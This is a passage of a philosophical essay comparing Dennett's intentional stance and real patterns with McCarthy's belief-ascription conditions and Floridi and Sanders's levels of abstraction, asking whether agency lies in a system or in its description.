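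Dennett describes how an enriched thermostat's state and its environment tightly constrain each other. If the thermostat stays in one state, only a very specific environment will suit it. If someone moves it to a different environment, it will detect the difference and change to a state that suits the new one. In the end, practically only one interpretation of its states makes sense, though others remain possible in principle. Human beings are an extreme case, since swapping someone's surroundings without changing their state of mind would require an almost perfect replica of the earth.

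Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into something that really represents the world. Simple thermostats, elaborate thermostats, household robots and people differ in degree, though the differences are so great that understanding a simple system reveals very little about how a complex one works inside. Under Floridi and Sanders's procedure, by contrast, a system either meets the three criteria at a given level of abstraction or does not.

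In this argument, "degree of belief" could mean either how much an observer gains by using the stance or how richly the system is connected to the world. Deep Blue scores high on the first and low on the second. Treating it as a player who wants to win helps enormously, but Dennett says that its beliefs and desires concern only the chess board, and that it would need vastly richer perception to deal with anything else. He does not say how to weigh the two measures against each other, so his scale does not rank every pair of systems.

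### McCarthy's conditions

McCarthy came to the subject from the design of intelligent programs. A program that plans trips, for example, has to reason about what travel agents and airline computers know. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) separated the question of whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate from the question of whether it is useful, which arise together in the lectern and light switch examples. The ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps someone understand the machine's structure or its past or future behaviour, or repair or improve it. Ascription is most straightforward for machines whose structure is known, such as thermostats, and most useful for systems whose structure is largely unknown.

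McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, but only modestly useful. He still wanted to include such cases, partly to provoke people who thought this kind of talk was sloppy. In a later draft, McCarthy (1983) compared leaving out the easy cases to starting the number system at two, on the grounds that nobody needs numbers to count nothing or a single thing.

Ascribing beliefs to a machine can be useful even to someone who has its complete program. The machine's current state may be impossible to observe, and a simulation of the machine and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. Ascribing beliefs can also support general conclusions that no finite number of simulations would establish, and it makes faults easier to find. For example, if a shared computer refuses to run a user's program, an engineer might hypothesize that it believes the user has just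 had a turn or has used up his quota. The engineer can often test such hypotheses with surprisingly little knowledge of the code.

McCarthy also states what makes one ascription better than another. He writes B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. Since anyone could invent such a B, he adds a condition, β(W, M, B), which holds if B is a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W. A good B ascribes beliefs that are reasonably consistent, include their own obvious consequences and change sensibly as information comes in. It also makes the machine's behaviour look like a rational pursuit of its goals.

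McCarthy's last criterion is economy. If two accounts explain the machine's outputs and changes of state equally well, and one ascribes only some of the beliefs that the other does, the smaller account is better. McCarthy notes that a stone is therefore ascribed no beliefs. The criterion also rules out ascribing beliefs to Dennett's lectern, since an account without beliefs explains its behaviour just as well. It probably does not rule out ascribing them to the light switch, because it compares sets of beliefs with each other and not with a wiring diagram, but the switch fails the test of usefulness.

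McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. Unlike Dennett, he ascribes no belief about whether the heating is on. McCarthy's version is preferable because it is more economical, since a belief about the heating would not help to explain anything the device does.

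McCarthy's paper suggests a reply to the objection in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that a thermostat's mechanism already explains all its behaviour. If we consider thermostats as a class, the same three beliefs describe one with a metal strip and one with an electronic sensor. This seems right, but it defends a generalisation about thermostats and does little to show that anyone needs to ascribe beliefs to a particular thermostat to understand it.

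McCarthy's conditions also permit ascriptions that do not help to predict behaviour. If someone cuts the wires between a thermostat and its furnace, an observer who expects the thermostat to warm a cold room will be wrong. McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows the room is too cold, because saying so may help someone to repair it.

In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) compared ascription to breaking a code. A long coded message almost never has two different solutions that both make sense, and he thought a reasonably elaborate robot would likewise have only one good interpretation. McGregor and colleagues found that the same behaviour can have many permissible ascriptions of very different kinds. The two positions are compatible because McGregor and colleagues require only that the behaviour be optimal, whereas McCarthy also requires economy and sensible changes of belief.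 McCarthy's claim of a single interpretation therefore depends mostly on these extra criteria, which he admitted were vague.

McCarthy also thought Dennett ascribed too much to chess computers. The programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and McCarthy blamed many of their weaknesses on this. None could represent the thought that Black had a weak pawn and that White might cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it. He similarly distinguished using a rule of logic from believing it, because believing it requires a language for talking about sentences. For Dennett, it makes no difference whether one says that the mouse believes "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left" or merely that it reasons according to this rule, since either way the observer predicts that it will go right.

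## Whether a stance is a kind of level of abstraction

Floridi thinks Dennett's stances fit easily into the method of levels of abstraction. In 2008, he grouped them with two similar schemes, one by the vision scientist David Marr and the other by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Each scheme has three parts, and Floridi held that each is "readily formalised" as a gradient of abstraction with three levels.

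Marr's scheme applies to systems that process information, such as a chess computer. The computational level specifies what the machine computes (a good move for each position) and why that suits the task. The algorithmic level specifies how it represents positions and the steps it follows to reach a move, and the implementational level specifies the circuits that carry out those steps. Many algorithms could compute the same moves, and many circuits could run the same algorithm. Pylyshyn's levels are semantic, syntactic and physical.

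Floridi's summary makes Dennett's stances look more like Marr's levels than they are. In the summary, the design stance concerns the general principles behind any system that could do the task, and the physical stance concerns how someone might build one. For Dennett, both are ways of predicting what a particular machine will do, the design stance from its actual program and the physical stance from its actual physical state, including any burnt-out parts. Marr's levels describe one working machine in three ways, so correct descriptions at different levels should agree. Dennett's stances rest on different assumptions about the machine, some of which may be false, so their predictions can conflict.

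Floridi also criticises the schemes of Marr, Pylyshyn and Dennett for conflating different kinds of level. A level of organisation is a layer the system itself supposedly has. A level of explanation reflects someone's interests, as when a student and a teacher approach the same exam question differently. A level of abstraction is only a set of observables. Floridi argues that all three schemes give explanation a privileged role and treat a level as right because it matches how the system is organised, without defending that view of its organisation. This hides their ontological commitments (the kinds of thing their descriptions assume exist).

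This criticism is only partly fair to Dennett. In 1971 he called the choice of stance pragmatic, and not right or wrong in itself. He later discussed openly what each stance assumes to exist, in *Real Patterns*, using John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in the game's grid is either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. At the physical level there are only cells, and nothing moves. At the design level there are gliders, five-cell patterns that travel across the grid, and eaters, which destroy them. A vast enough pattern could work as a computer and play chess, and an observer who realised this could describe it in terms of positions and moves instead. Dennett calls the change from cells to gliders an "ontological shift". But he justifies such shifts by how much easier they make prediction,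 so Floridi is right that explanation and prediction have a privileged role.

The example also needs more than three levels, because Dennett assigns both the gliders and the symbols of the computer built from them to the design stance. Floridi's proposal allows for this, since a gradient can have any finite number of levels.

### What a gradient requires

A gradient consists of a finite set of levels, each with a predicate that specifies the permitted behaviour, and relations between the observables of different levels. The relations make it possible to translate a predicate from one level to another. For example, "the light is red, amber or green" becomes a condition on wavelengths once someone specifies which wavelengths count as which colour. Floridi defines the translation as follows:

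the translated predicate is true of a concrete state c = some abstract state is related to c and satisfies the abstract predicate

The levels are consistent if every state permitted at the concrete level satisfies the translated predicate:

c is permitted at the concrete level ⇒ c satisfies the translated predicate

Suppose an engineer's predicate for a traffic light permitted a wavelength of 470 nanometres, which is blue. No colour permitted at the driver's level corresponds to that wavelength, so the two levels would not form a gradient. The condition makes sense only for levels linked by a non-empty relation, because an empty relation translates every predicate into one that no state satisfies.

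In a nested gradient, each level is linked only to the next, and every concrete state corresponds to exactly one abstract state. Several concrete states can share an abstract one, as wavelengths of 630 and 700 nanometres both count as red. In a disjoint gradient, the levels have no observables in common and no relations link them. Floridi's example is Cartesian dualism, which describes the brain with one set of observables and the mind with another. A disjoint gradient would not suit Dennett, who thinks a chess computer's circuits produce the same moves that an opponent explains by attributing beliefs to the computer. A nested gradient seems the natural choice, but Floridi does not specify which kind he means.

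### The intentional stance written as a level

Floridi does not write out any of the stances as a level, and neither does Dennett. The following reconstruction for a chess computer is therefore neither author's own. It uses three observables:

- b, the position that the computer believes is on the board
- d, the result that it wants, either to win or to avoid losing
- m, the move that it makes

The rules of chess fix the possible values of b and m, and d has two. The predicate permits only rational action:

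m is one of the best moves for achieving d in position b

This satisfies Floridi's definition of a level of abstraction with a behaviour, and it reproduces Dennett's procedure. An opponent who ascribes to the other player a belief about the position and a desire to win will predict one of the best attempts to win.

Chess suits the method of levels of abstraction because its rules determine every possible position in advance. It is much less clear what set of values an observable for a person's beliefs should have, since beliefs can be about almost anything, including other beliefs. Floridi leaves open whether the method works for the mind at all.

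A design level for the same computer needs two observables, the contents of its memory and its output. The predicate permits only the output that the program computes from those contents. To link the levels, an observer could say that the computer believes whatever position its memory represents and wants whatever result its rule for scoring positions tends to promote. Each output corresponds to the move it encodes.

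### When the program blunders

The program that looks only two moves ahead and takes a knight at the cost of a rook is following its design, so the design level permits this behaviour. The intentional level describes the computer as knowing the position, wanting to win and making a bad move, a combination that the predicate forbids. The consistency condition fails, so the two levels do not form a gradient.

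The same problem arises at the design level. In the Game of Life, stray debris can drift into the chess-playing pattern and break it. The rule for cells allows this, but a design level that describes only a working computer does not.

In their 2004 report, Floridi and Sanders call this kind of mismatch emergence. A behaviour is emergent if it occurs at the concrete level but its translation breaks the abstract predicate, so the blunder would count as emergent. But they define emergence only for nested gradients, where each concrete state has exactly one abstract counterpart, and the consistency condition requires that counterpart to satisfy the abstract predicate. Together, these definitions make emergence impossible. Their own example, the fairness of a coin, does not fit the definition either. Fairness shows up only over many tosses, but no series of tosses violates the abstract rule that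 each toss gives heads or tails. Floridi and Sanders would have to relax the consistency condition to keep their account of emergence, and doing so would also allow the blunder.

An observer can keep the condition as it is and weaken the rationality predicate. Permitting every legal move would restore consistency, but the observer could predict almost nothing from the level. A better option is to permit only the best moves for a player who looks two moves ahead. The observer could then predict the blunder, though the level would include a fact about the program's design. Dennett's observer could learn this fact from the games by lowering the initial estimate of the machine's rationality.

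The observer could also allow for errors. Dennett imagines a gambler, Jones, who bets on the next item in a series. Jones relies on a simple pattern that he knows is often wrong, and he allows for this when he chooses his odds. To do the same for chess, the observer needs a level that records a whole series of moves. The predicate might then require at least 32 of the computer's 40 moves in a game to be among the best. Floridi and Sanders allow this, because they count the frequency of a value as an observable. This version is probably closest to Dennett's practice, as he accepts some errors in exchange for much easier predictions. But a predicate is either true or false of a state, so it cannot express that a move is *probably* good. It limits only the total number of errors, so any single move could still be a blunder.

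Observers can also restore consistency by keeping the predicate and changing the beliefs. Perhaps the computer took the knight because it believed that its rook was safe. But if observers can choose the beliefs after seeing the move, they can make any behaviour look rational. McGregor and colleagues' proof that every system has at least one permissible ascription shows that consistency would then mean little. Observers therefore have to fix the relation between memory and belief before the test. Dennett's observer of the Game of Life does this by deciding which patterns of cells count as which chess symbols before predicting the next one.

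Such a relation is often unavailable. An observer can predict that a mouse will avoid a cat without knowing which of its brain states correspond to a belief about the cat. Dennett does not think a creature must explicitly represent the rules its thinking follows, any more than a bird's wing must represent the principles of aerodynamics. The observer of the mouse can use an intentional level by itself, but does not yet have a gradient, because Floridi requires explicit relations between the levels of a gradient.

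### Rival beliefs

Even when a program plays perfectly, a nested gradient may be too strict for Dennett. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* reports that he denies that ascriptions of mental content can always be highly determinate. Suppose a chess program scores positions only by counting pieces. One observer says it wants to win, and another says it wants to avoid losing. In many positions the same move is best for both purposes, and the program's memory contains nothing about results. If the two ascriptions fit its play equally well, the same memory state corresponds to two intentional states, one with each desire, which a nested gradient does not allow.

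Floridi's more general definition does allow it. The consistency condition requires only that each permitted concrete state have at least one permitted abstract counterpart, so a state can have several. This objection therefore does not defeat Floridi's claim that the stances form a gradient, provided he does not mean a nested gradient.

Alternatively, each observer could have a separate level. The level with the desire to win and the level with the desire to avoid losing would each be linked to the design level, and each memory state would have only one counterpart at each of these two levels. Floridi allows such branching gradients as well as linear ones. This seems the better translation, because it keeps the two ascriptions apart for comparison. It also makes the intentional stance a method for producing levels of abstraction, one for each way of ascribing beliefs and desires, rather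 than a single level.

Dennett's example of the gamblers shows why the comparison may not favor either side. Brown finds a regularity in what Jones dismisses as noise, so Brown's predictions are wrong only about 5% of the time, but they take much more work. Jones makes more mistakes but places more bets, and may end up just as rich. Dennett thinks there may be no grounds for calling either of them wrong.

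### Whether a belief can be an observable

The translation assumes that beliefs and desires can be observables. Floridi's definition supports this, since it allows an observable to be an artefact of a conceptual model built purely for analysis. In their 2004 report, Floridi and Sanders are even more permissive and require only that an observable be well typed. They accept an observable that records whether a program will eventually stop, although no algorithm can determine this for every program. By this standard, b and d are clearly observables.

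Elsewhere Floridi seems to exclude beliefs. In *The Ethics of Information* (2013), he considers the objection that a moral agent needs intentional states, and replies that the objection presupposes privileged access to the agent's mind. He adds that stating the level of abstraction guarantees that an analysis is based "only on what is observable". This argument needs a narrower sense of "observable", namely what an observer can detect from outside. If Floridi uses the narrow sense throughout, he can no longer count whether a program stops as an observable. If he uses the broad sense, stating a level does not exclude beliefs.

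Floridi's reply is also a poor argument against Dennett, because Dennett's observer ascribes beliefs from a system's situation, needs and behaviour, without privileged access. Floridi could treat beliefs as he treats goals, which an observer may add to a level of abstraction but need not. He could then still hold that an agent needs no mental states, while letting an observer use a level that includes them.

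### A rule for choosing frames

If the intentional stance is a method for producing levels, it might also help an observer choose among them. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) suggest something similar in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They work on reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error to achieve a goal. They argue that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a reference frame, which consists of four commitments, one for each condition of agency. The conditions, drawn largely from a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, are that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to pursue them.

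An observer has to choose where to draw the boundary around an agent, because most systems have several plausible ones. If someone feels their way with a stick, the agent could be the person alone or the person and the stick together. If a learning program contains a neural network, the agent could include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. This choice can change the agent's technical properties, including which strategy is best for it.

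The frame must also include a set of causal variables, which determine whether the system is the source of its actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is presumably not the source of its fall, whereas a bird is the source of its wingbeats. Earlier work by Kenton and colleagues gives a method for finding agents in a causal model, but the result depends on the model's variables, so the same situation can contain an agent under one choice of variables and none under another.

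A third commitment determines which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and one could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour face the same problem. If every outcome is equally rewarding, any behaviour is optimal, so observed behaviour never rules out this empty goal. They therefore add further principles, such as a preference for simpler explanations. Abel and colleagues count Dennett's test of usefulness as another such principle.

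Finally, the observer must decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A program that always gives the same output for the same input changes its behaviour whenever the input changes, but the rule it follows stays fixed. It is adaptive only if a change of output alone counts as adaptation. The observer faces a similar choice with MENACE, which changes its rule at the tournament level but follows a fixed one at the system level.

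Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, which goes further than their examples support. The examples show that people can reasonably choose different frames and sometimes reach different verdicts, but not that every choice is equally good or that the verdict changes for every system. A person, for example, might count as an agent in every reasonable frame. The argument is explicitly philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. In physics, observers who measure different speeds for the same train can convert one measurement into the other. A theory of agency would need a similar way to convert between frames, and the relations in Floridi's gradients could provide part of it.

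Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing frames are defensible. One possibility they suggest is turning the intentional stance into a rule that selects frames by their predictive or explanatory power. Floridi and Sanders's method would then make explicit what each description includes, and Dennett's would determine which description to use. The two accounts would no longer give competing answers about the hospital thermostat. Floridi judges that it is not an agent at a particular level, and Dennett claims that describing it with beliefs and desires has some predictive value.

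This division of labour could also explain why the everyday description of people in terms of beliefs and desires seems privileged among levels, a question Floridi leaves open. On Dennett's account, evolution and culture have equipped people with patterns that give good enough predictions with manageable effort. The description would then be privileged because it suits creatures like us, who have limited time and powers of calculation.

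The rule would still not decide whether MENACE is an agent. An opponent who cannot see into the boxes would use the tournament level, at which MENACE is an agent. Someone who can count the beads can calculate the exact probability of every move, but has to keep track of about 300 boxes. To choose between these levels, the rule would have to specify how much extra effort a gain in accuracy is worth, which is what Jones and Brown disagree about.

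Choosing a frame by its usefulness also risks circularity, because the frame includes a decision about which goals are meaningful, and usefulness is one way to make that decision. To avoid this, an observer needs an independent measure of usefulness, such as the number of correct predictions for a given amount of calculation. But prediction is only one purpose among several, and Floridi holds that people have to justify the purpose for which they choose a level. A hospital investigating a patient's death, for example, might need a different description of its thermostat from the one that best predicts the ward's temperature.

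## Whether agency is in the system or in the description

Both accounts make agency depend on a description, and people choose descriptions because they are useful. Floridi holds that the world limits which descriptions succeed, and Dennett holds that some descriptions capture patterns that exist whether or not anyone has noticed them. So neither accepts that agency exists only in the description, as constellations exist only in the way people group the stars.

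### Models as designs

Floridi thinks that people design models, rather than discovering or inventing them. An architect chooses what house to build, but the ground and the materials limit her plans. Similarly, someone who models MENACE, the matchbox machine, chooses which variables to record but cannot choose the values they take during a game.

Choosing a level also commits the modeller to the existence of certain kinds of thing. Someone who describes a traffic light with only the values red, amber and green accepts that it is of the Roman kind, which never shows red and amber together. Recording the actual values then commits the modeller to particular facts about that light. An observer who records a machine's play over a whole tournament likewise allows that its way of playing might change, but only the recorded play can show whether it does.

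Floridi calls his position liminal realism ("liminal" means "at a threshold") because it lies between internal and external realism. Internal realists hold that the kinds and structures people find in the world depend only on people's concepts, while external realists hold that they belong to the world independently of anyone's concepts. In *A Defence of Informational Structural Realism*, Floridi adds that models rest on differences that exist independently of any mind, such as that between a black dot and the white paper around it. He infers that a system, whatever it may be in itself, must have some structure that people can model.

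If an observer can successfully model MENACE as a machine that learns from defeat, something about the machine must make its later moves depend on earlier results. This dependence is a fact about the matchboxes and their operator, and it would hold even if nobody had described them. Floridi thinks the question of whether it amounts to agency has no answer until someone specifies a level of abstraction.

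Floridi compares questions asked without specifying a level of abstraction to Kant's question of whether the world has a beginning in time. Kant rejected both answers because he thought time belongs to the way people experience the world, not to the world in itself. Floridi agrees that it makes no sense to ask whether a system is finite in itself, since finiteness is a feature of the interface through which someone examines it. If agency is like this, it is a mistake to say either that MENACE really is an agent or that it really is not.

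Floridi treats Kant's puzzle about freedom differently. He says that models always show events happening through natural causes, but that this leaves open whether the systems themselves are free. His three criteria for agency leave little room for a similar question that no model can settle, because whether a system is interactive, autonomous or adaptable depends on the chosen observables.

### Ranking levels

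Floridi requires a model to pass two kinds of check, so stating its level of abstraction is not enough to justify it. Validation tests whether the model fits the data and serves its purpose, and verification tests whether each step in building it meets the requirements set by earlier steps. A tournament-level model of MENACE would fail validation if MENACE played corner openings no less often after a long run of defeats. The model would fail verification if it implied changes in play that the bead counts could not produce.

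Floridi compares the levels in a gradient to the interlocking answers of a crossword. Answers that fit together may still differ from the setter's, but each crossing word leaves fewer possibilities. The comparison is imperfect because a crossword has a correct solution, whereas Floridi denies that models uncover the intrinsic nature of anything. He thinks adequacy and coherence are "the most we can hope for".

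A critic can still object that the choice of level is arbitrary. MENACE is an agent at only one of three levels, so people can apparently call it an agent or deny that it is one by choosing the level that suits them. A company might describe its software as an agent when something goes wrong and as a simple tool when selling it. Floridi answers that people can rank levels, and that most things are not agents at any level. Otherwise, he says, people could end up asking whether a magnetic strip for kitchen knives is morally accountable.

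The magnetic strip is a harder case than he suggests. Suppose an observer records only which knives people place on it and which ones stay up. The strip is interactive, because placing a knife on it is an input. It is autonomous, because on hot days its pull weakens slightly and the heaviest knife falls without any recorded cause. Over the years, knocks from the knives weaken the magnet permanently, until a knife that used to stay up no longer does, so the strip's interactions have changed the rule by which it responds. At this level the strip meets all three criteria, as MENACE does at the tournament level, because in both cases the observer cannot see the state that explains the change.

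Floridi could reply that this is a bad level, because including two more observables, the temperature and the strength of the magnet, would explain everything the strip does while adding little complexity. This reply is reasonable, but it changes his claim to say that the strip is not an agent at any *good* level. Deciding what is an agent now involves ranking levels.

Whether that makes agency a fact depends on how levels are ranked. Floridi counts a level's fit to its purpose as well as qualities such as simplicity and predictive power, but he does not say how to weigh these against each other. Any comparison of levels must also be made at some level. Floridi says, for example, that whether one can compare a ranch house with a Tuscan villa depends on the level at which one compares them. People who share a purpose can therefore settle which level is better, but those who disagree about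 the purpose have no neutral level at which to compare them.

Ranking can therefore establish that one level serves a purpose better than another, and that the system is an agent at the better level. This is an objective fact, just as one map of a city can be objectively better than another for cycling, but it depends on the system, the level and the purpose together. An engineer who wants to save fuel and a hospital that wants to prevent another death could reach different verdicts on the same self-adjusting heating system, and both could be right. Floridi's answer refutes the charge that every level is as good as any other, but it does not give a realist about agency a verdict that holds for every purpose.

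### What the Martian misses

Dennett arrived at his position by answering a similar objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Martian who predicts people's behavior from the movements of particles comes from that objection. In Dennett's telling, such Martians could work out the Dow Jones index's closing figure days in advance without ascribing a belief to anyone. Whether someone is a believer would then seem to depend on the observer's limitations.

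Dennett replies that the Martians would make no false predictions but would still miss that different physical events could have had the same effect. They correctly predict how a stockbroker's fingers will move and his vocal cords vibrate as he telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors. But he could have used different movements, or somebody else could have placed the order, without changing what the market did next. Dennett compares this to a spark plug. Someone who can describe the plug precisely but does not realise that other devices would work in the same socket has not understood the engine.

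The Martians could perhaps find this pattern without ascribing beliefs. If they can calculate what the broker will do, they can presumably also calculate what would have happened if he had moved differently. After enough of these calculations, they would notice that a huge number of different movements have the same effect on the market, and could group them together. They might then describe the market as a machine that processes orders, which would be closer to the design stance than to the intentional stance. Dennett's argument shows that a description in terms of particles leaves out a real regularity, but he needs a further argument to show that only beliefs and desires capture it.

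Dennett argues that the Martians cannot avoid the intentional stance entirely. If they observe, form theories and communicate, they have to treat themselves as having beliefs. They therefore already have the concept of a believer, and their mistake is to apply it only to themselves when it also applies to other beings.

### Bars of black dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett explains what he means by a pattern with six printed rectangles, or frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced all six. It printed ten black dots, then ten white dots and so on, which gives five black bars, and then corrupted the result with random noise. Bedau and Humphreys (2008), in *Emergence*, reprint the essay, in which the noise rates are as follows:

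| Frame | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25% | 10% | 25% | 1% | 33% | 50% |

The bars in frame D are obvious. Frame F looks like pure static, though Dennett says the same program made it. He would not say that frame F still contains the bars, hidden under the noise, because he thinks there is something contradictory about a pattern that nobody could discern even in principle. For him, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every dot. Frame D can be described more briefly by describing the bars and listing the few dots that do not fit. Frame F has so many exceptions that mentioning the bars does not shorten the description.

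This test would be worthless if people could shorten any description by inventing a convenient language. Someone could call the last frame "F" and transmit a single letter. Dennett replies that a description has to belong to a system that could describe any frame of 900 dots. A system with a separate name for every possible frame would need names as long as the full list of dots.

A pattern can be real even if nobody finds the shorter description. If someone converted the dots of frame B into a string of letters and digits, most people would see no pattern in it, although the string would contain the same information. Expert chess players recall positions from real games far better than random arrangements of the same pieces, while novices find both equally hard. Dennett concludes that creatures with other senses or interests might easily perceive patterns that people cannot, and that those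 patterns would have existed all along.

Dennett uses Conway's Game of Life to put a human observer in the Martian's position. Nothing in this world is hidden, and anyone who applies the rule for cells can predict every later state of the grid without error. He quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing pattern containing a general-purpose computer would need about 10 trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre across, the screen would be about three kilometres wide, and the pattern would look like a hazy glow to anyone far enough away to see all of it. If the computer were playing chess, an observer who suspected this could work out the likely next move in her head, but without that suspicion she could calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps and never learn that a game was going on.

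The rule for cells already accounts for everything that happens in the grid, so the chess player is not something additional to the cells. Dennett similarly asks whether gliders really move or whether there are only patterns of cells that move. Anyone who prefers the second answer still has to decide whether those patterns are real.

Dennett's test may admit too many patterns. *Is any pattern nonreal?* (McAllister 2026) compares Dennett's view with that of the philosophers Bogen and Woodward, who held that data contain many patterns but the world contains relatively few phenomena. In 1997 McAllister criticised them for giving no coherent account of how to tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon. Compression alone does not provide one. A long chance run of heads in a series of coin tosses shortens the description of the tosses so far, but it doesn't help predict the next one. Dennett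 partly answers this problem by treating each frame as a window on a larger body of data and imagining people betting on the next dot. A gambler who relied on a fluke would soon lose money. A pattern used to ascribe agency should therefore also continue beyond the data in which it was found.

### Mild realism and its critics

Dennett calls his position mild realism because he thinks there is always an objective fact about how well the intentional stance works on a person, but not always one about exactly what that person believes. When people contradict or deceive themselves, a strong realist would say that they still have definite beliefs, which the stance fails to reveal. Dennett thinks there may be nothing more to find out in such cases, although when and why this happens is an objective matter.

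Dennett's most extreme example is a woman, Ella. Brown and Jones interpret her differently, but both predict her behaviour well and they usually agree. Then Brown predicts that she will take her own life, and Jones disagrees. If she does, Jones can count this among the errors he allowed for, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted her dinner order. Dennett holds that the two patterns could be equally real and that the observer could choose either. This seems too generous to Jones, because it treats a mistake about Ella's death as no worse than a mistake about her dinner. For a doctor or a friend, Brown's interpretation would plainly be better.

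But Brown and Jones both treat Ella as an agent, and both make successful predictions by doing so. Dennett can therefore be more of a realist about whether someone has beliefs and desires than about which ones they have.

Dennett's position drew criticism from realists and from their opponents. He had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, whereas Dennett wants the pattern in a person's actions to be real. Fred Dretske objected that centres of gravity are real. Dennett answered that they are abstract objects, which anyone can define at will, and as an example he defined the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. Centres of gravity deserve to be taken more seriously than that because they help to represent real forces, and he thinks that beliefs do too, for a similar reason.

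Jerry Fodor held the stricter view that beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain, written in something like an inner language. Dennett replied with another set of frames. A program scattered black dots around five evenly spaced centres, which produced blurred bars. It then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appeared, although no part of the program drew an edge. Similarly, the definite beliefs that people ascribe to each other might result from many small processes, none of which is a belief. Dennett concluded only that the success of the intentional stance does not show that Fodor is right, and left open whether he is.

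Dennett uses the success of the intentional stance against Richard Rorty, who thought the pattern existed only for the observer. Rorty might say that talk of beliefs seems to work because the people who use it encourage each other. Dennett replies that astrologers also encourage each other, but people have only ever got rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, never by betting on them. Paul Churchland agreed that the stance predicts well, but he expected neuroscience to discover a far better pattern that would replace the stance. Dennett considers this possible but unlikely. A complete description of the brain would produce fewer errors, but it might be so long and hard to use that people would have little reason to switch.

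Dennett also argues that patterns can be causes, in reply to the suspicion that only particles are. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign would presumably attract a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by would understand it, and changing its meaning would affect the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. An experimenter could test this by varying one thing at a time, which is how people normally establish causes. If this is right, what people believe affects what happens, even though the particles obey the same laws throughout.

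### Flexible and inflexible systems

By Dennett's test, a chess program's desire to win could be as real as a person's. In *Artificial Moral Patients*, Nye and Yoldas try to avoid this result while keeping his idea of a real pattern. They argue that people could harm or benefit an AI system in a morally important sense only if it had mental states. To have them, it would need to be what they call a true intentional system, whose representations and goals combine flexibly with many others.

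Nye and Yoldas accept that ascribing goals to a chess program may capture a kind of real pattern. But a person who understands what it is to move a chess piece can also use the idea of movement when she rearranges her furniture, whereas the program's corresponding states affect only its chess. They therefore argue that nothing in the program makes those states *about* pieces or winning. People describe the states that way because they built the program to play chess. The same program could presumably control a simulated battle with equivalent rules, and its states would suit that just as well.

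They explain what a state represents with a theory called success semantics, which they take from the philosopher J. T. Whyte. It has two main parts:

- A state represents that *p* if it tends to combine with the system's goals to cause behaviour that would achieve those goals if *p* were true.
- A state is a goal for an outcome if it tends to combine with the system's representations to cause behaviour that would bring about that outcome if they were accurate.

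Suppose Mary wants exactly one desk in her room, and a brain state leads her to refuse a friend's offer of a desk. Refusing achieves her goal if the room already has a desk, so the state represents the room as already having one. If she wanted an empty room, the same state should lead her to remove the desk.

The two parts define representations and goals in terms of each other, which looks circular. Nye and Yoldas avoid the circle by starting from basic goals, such as the goal of tasting cherries. Getting the taste makes the goal go away and makes the creature more likely to repeat whatever led to the taste the next time the goal is active. A chess program that never learns has no basic goals in this sense, since winning does not change how it plays.

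Dennett agrees that a system with few connections to the world has beliefs with little definite content, but he treats this as a matter of degree and does not exclude the chess program. Nye and Yoldas set a threshold, though they do not specify how many tasks a system's goals and representations must serve to meet it. In 2021, they thought it extremely unlikely that any AI system had met it, because AI systems then performed such a narrow range of tasks. That reason does not apply to current general-purpose systems, so one would have to examine directly whether they have basic goals and representations that combine in the required way.

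Their argument suggests that agency may be in the system in some cases and in the description in others. A chess program's behaviour is in the program, but whether that behaviour is about chess depends largely on the people who use it. A person or an octopus uses the same representations for so many purposes that an observer has much less freedom to reinterpret those representations.

### Where the accounts differ

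Floridi and Dennett differ partly in emphasis. When Floridi claims that most things are agents at no level, he is talking about every possible level, including those nobody has used. By the same reasoning, a level at which MENACE is an agent existed before anyone studied the machine, just as Dennett's patterns exist before anyone finds them. Floridi can accept this and still insist that any judgment about agency must be made at a stated level.

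Dennett's patterns also depend on a starting description. The black bars appear in a record of which dots are black and which are white. Rewriting this record in another notation preserves them, but a record of how the paper feels would not contain them. In Floridi's terms, Dennett chose his observables before he looked for a pattern.

Structural realism also connects the two approaches. Structural realists hold that successful theories reveal how things are related, whatever those things are in themselves. Floridi defends an informational version, in which the things are themselves structures made up of mind-independent differences. He starts from James Ladyman's 1998 distinction between two kinds of structural realism. Ladyman later adopted Dennett's idea of real patterns. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, he describes how philosophers extended the idea from beliefs to the objects of various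 sciences, and says that it was central to the metaphysics he and Ross proposed in 2007. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, extends it to the self and ordinary objects.

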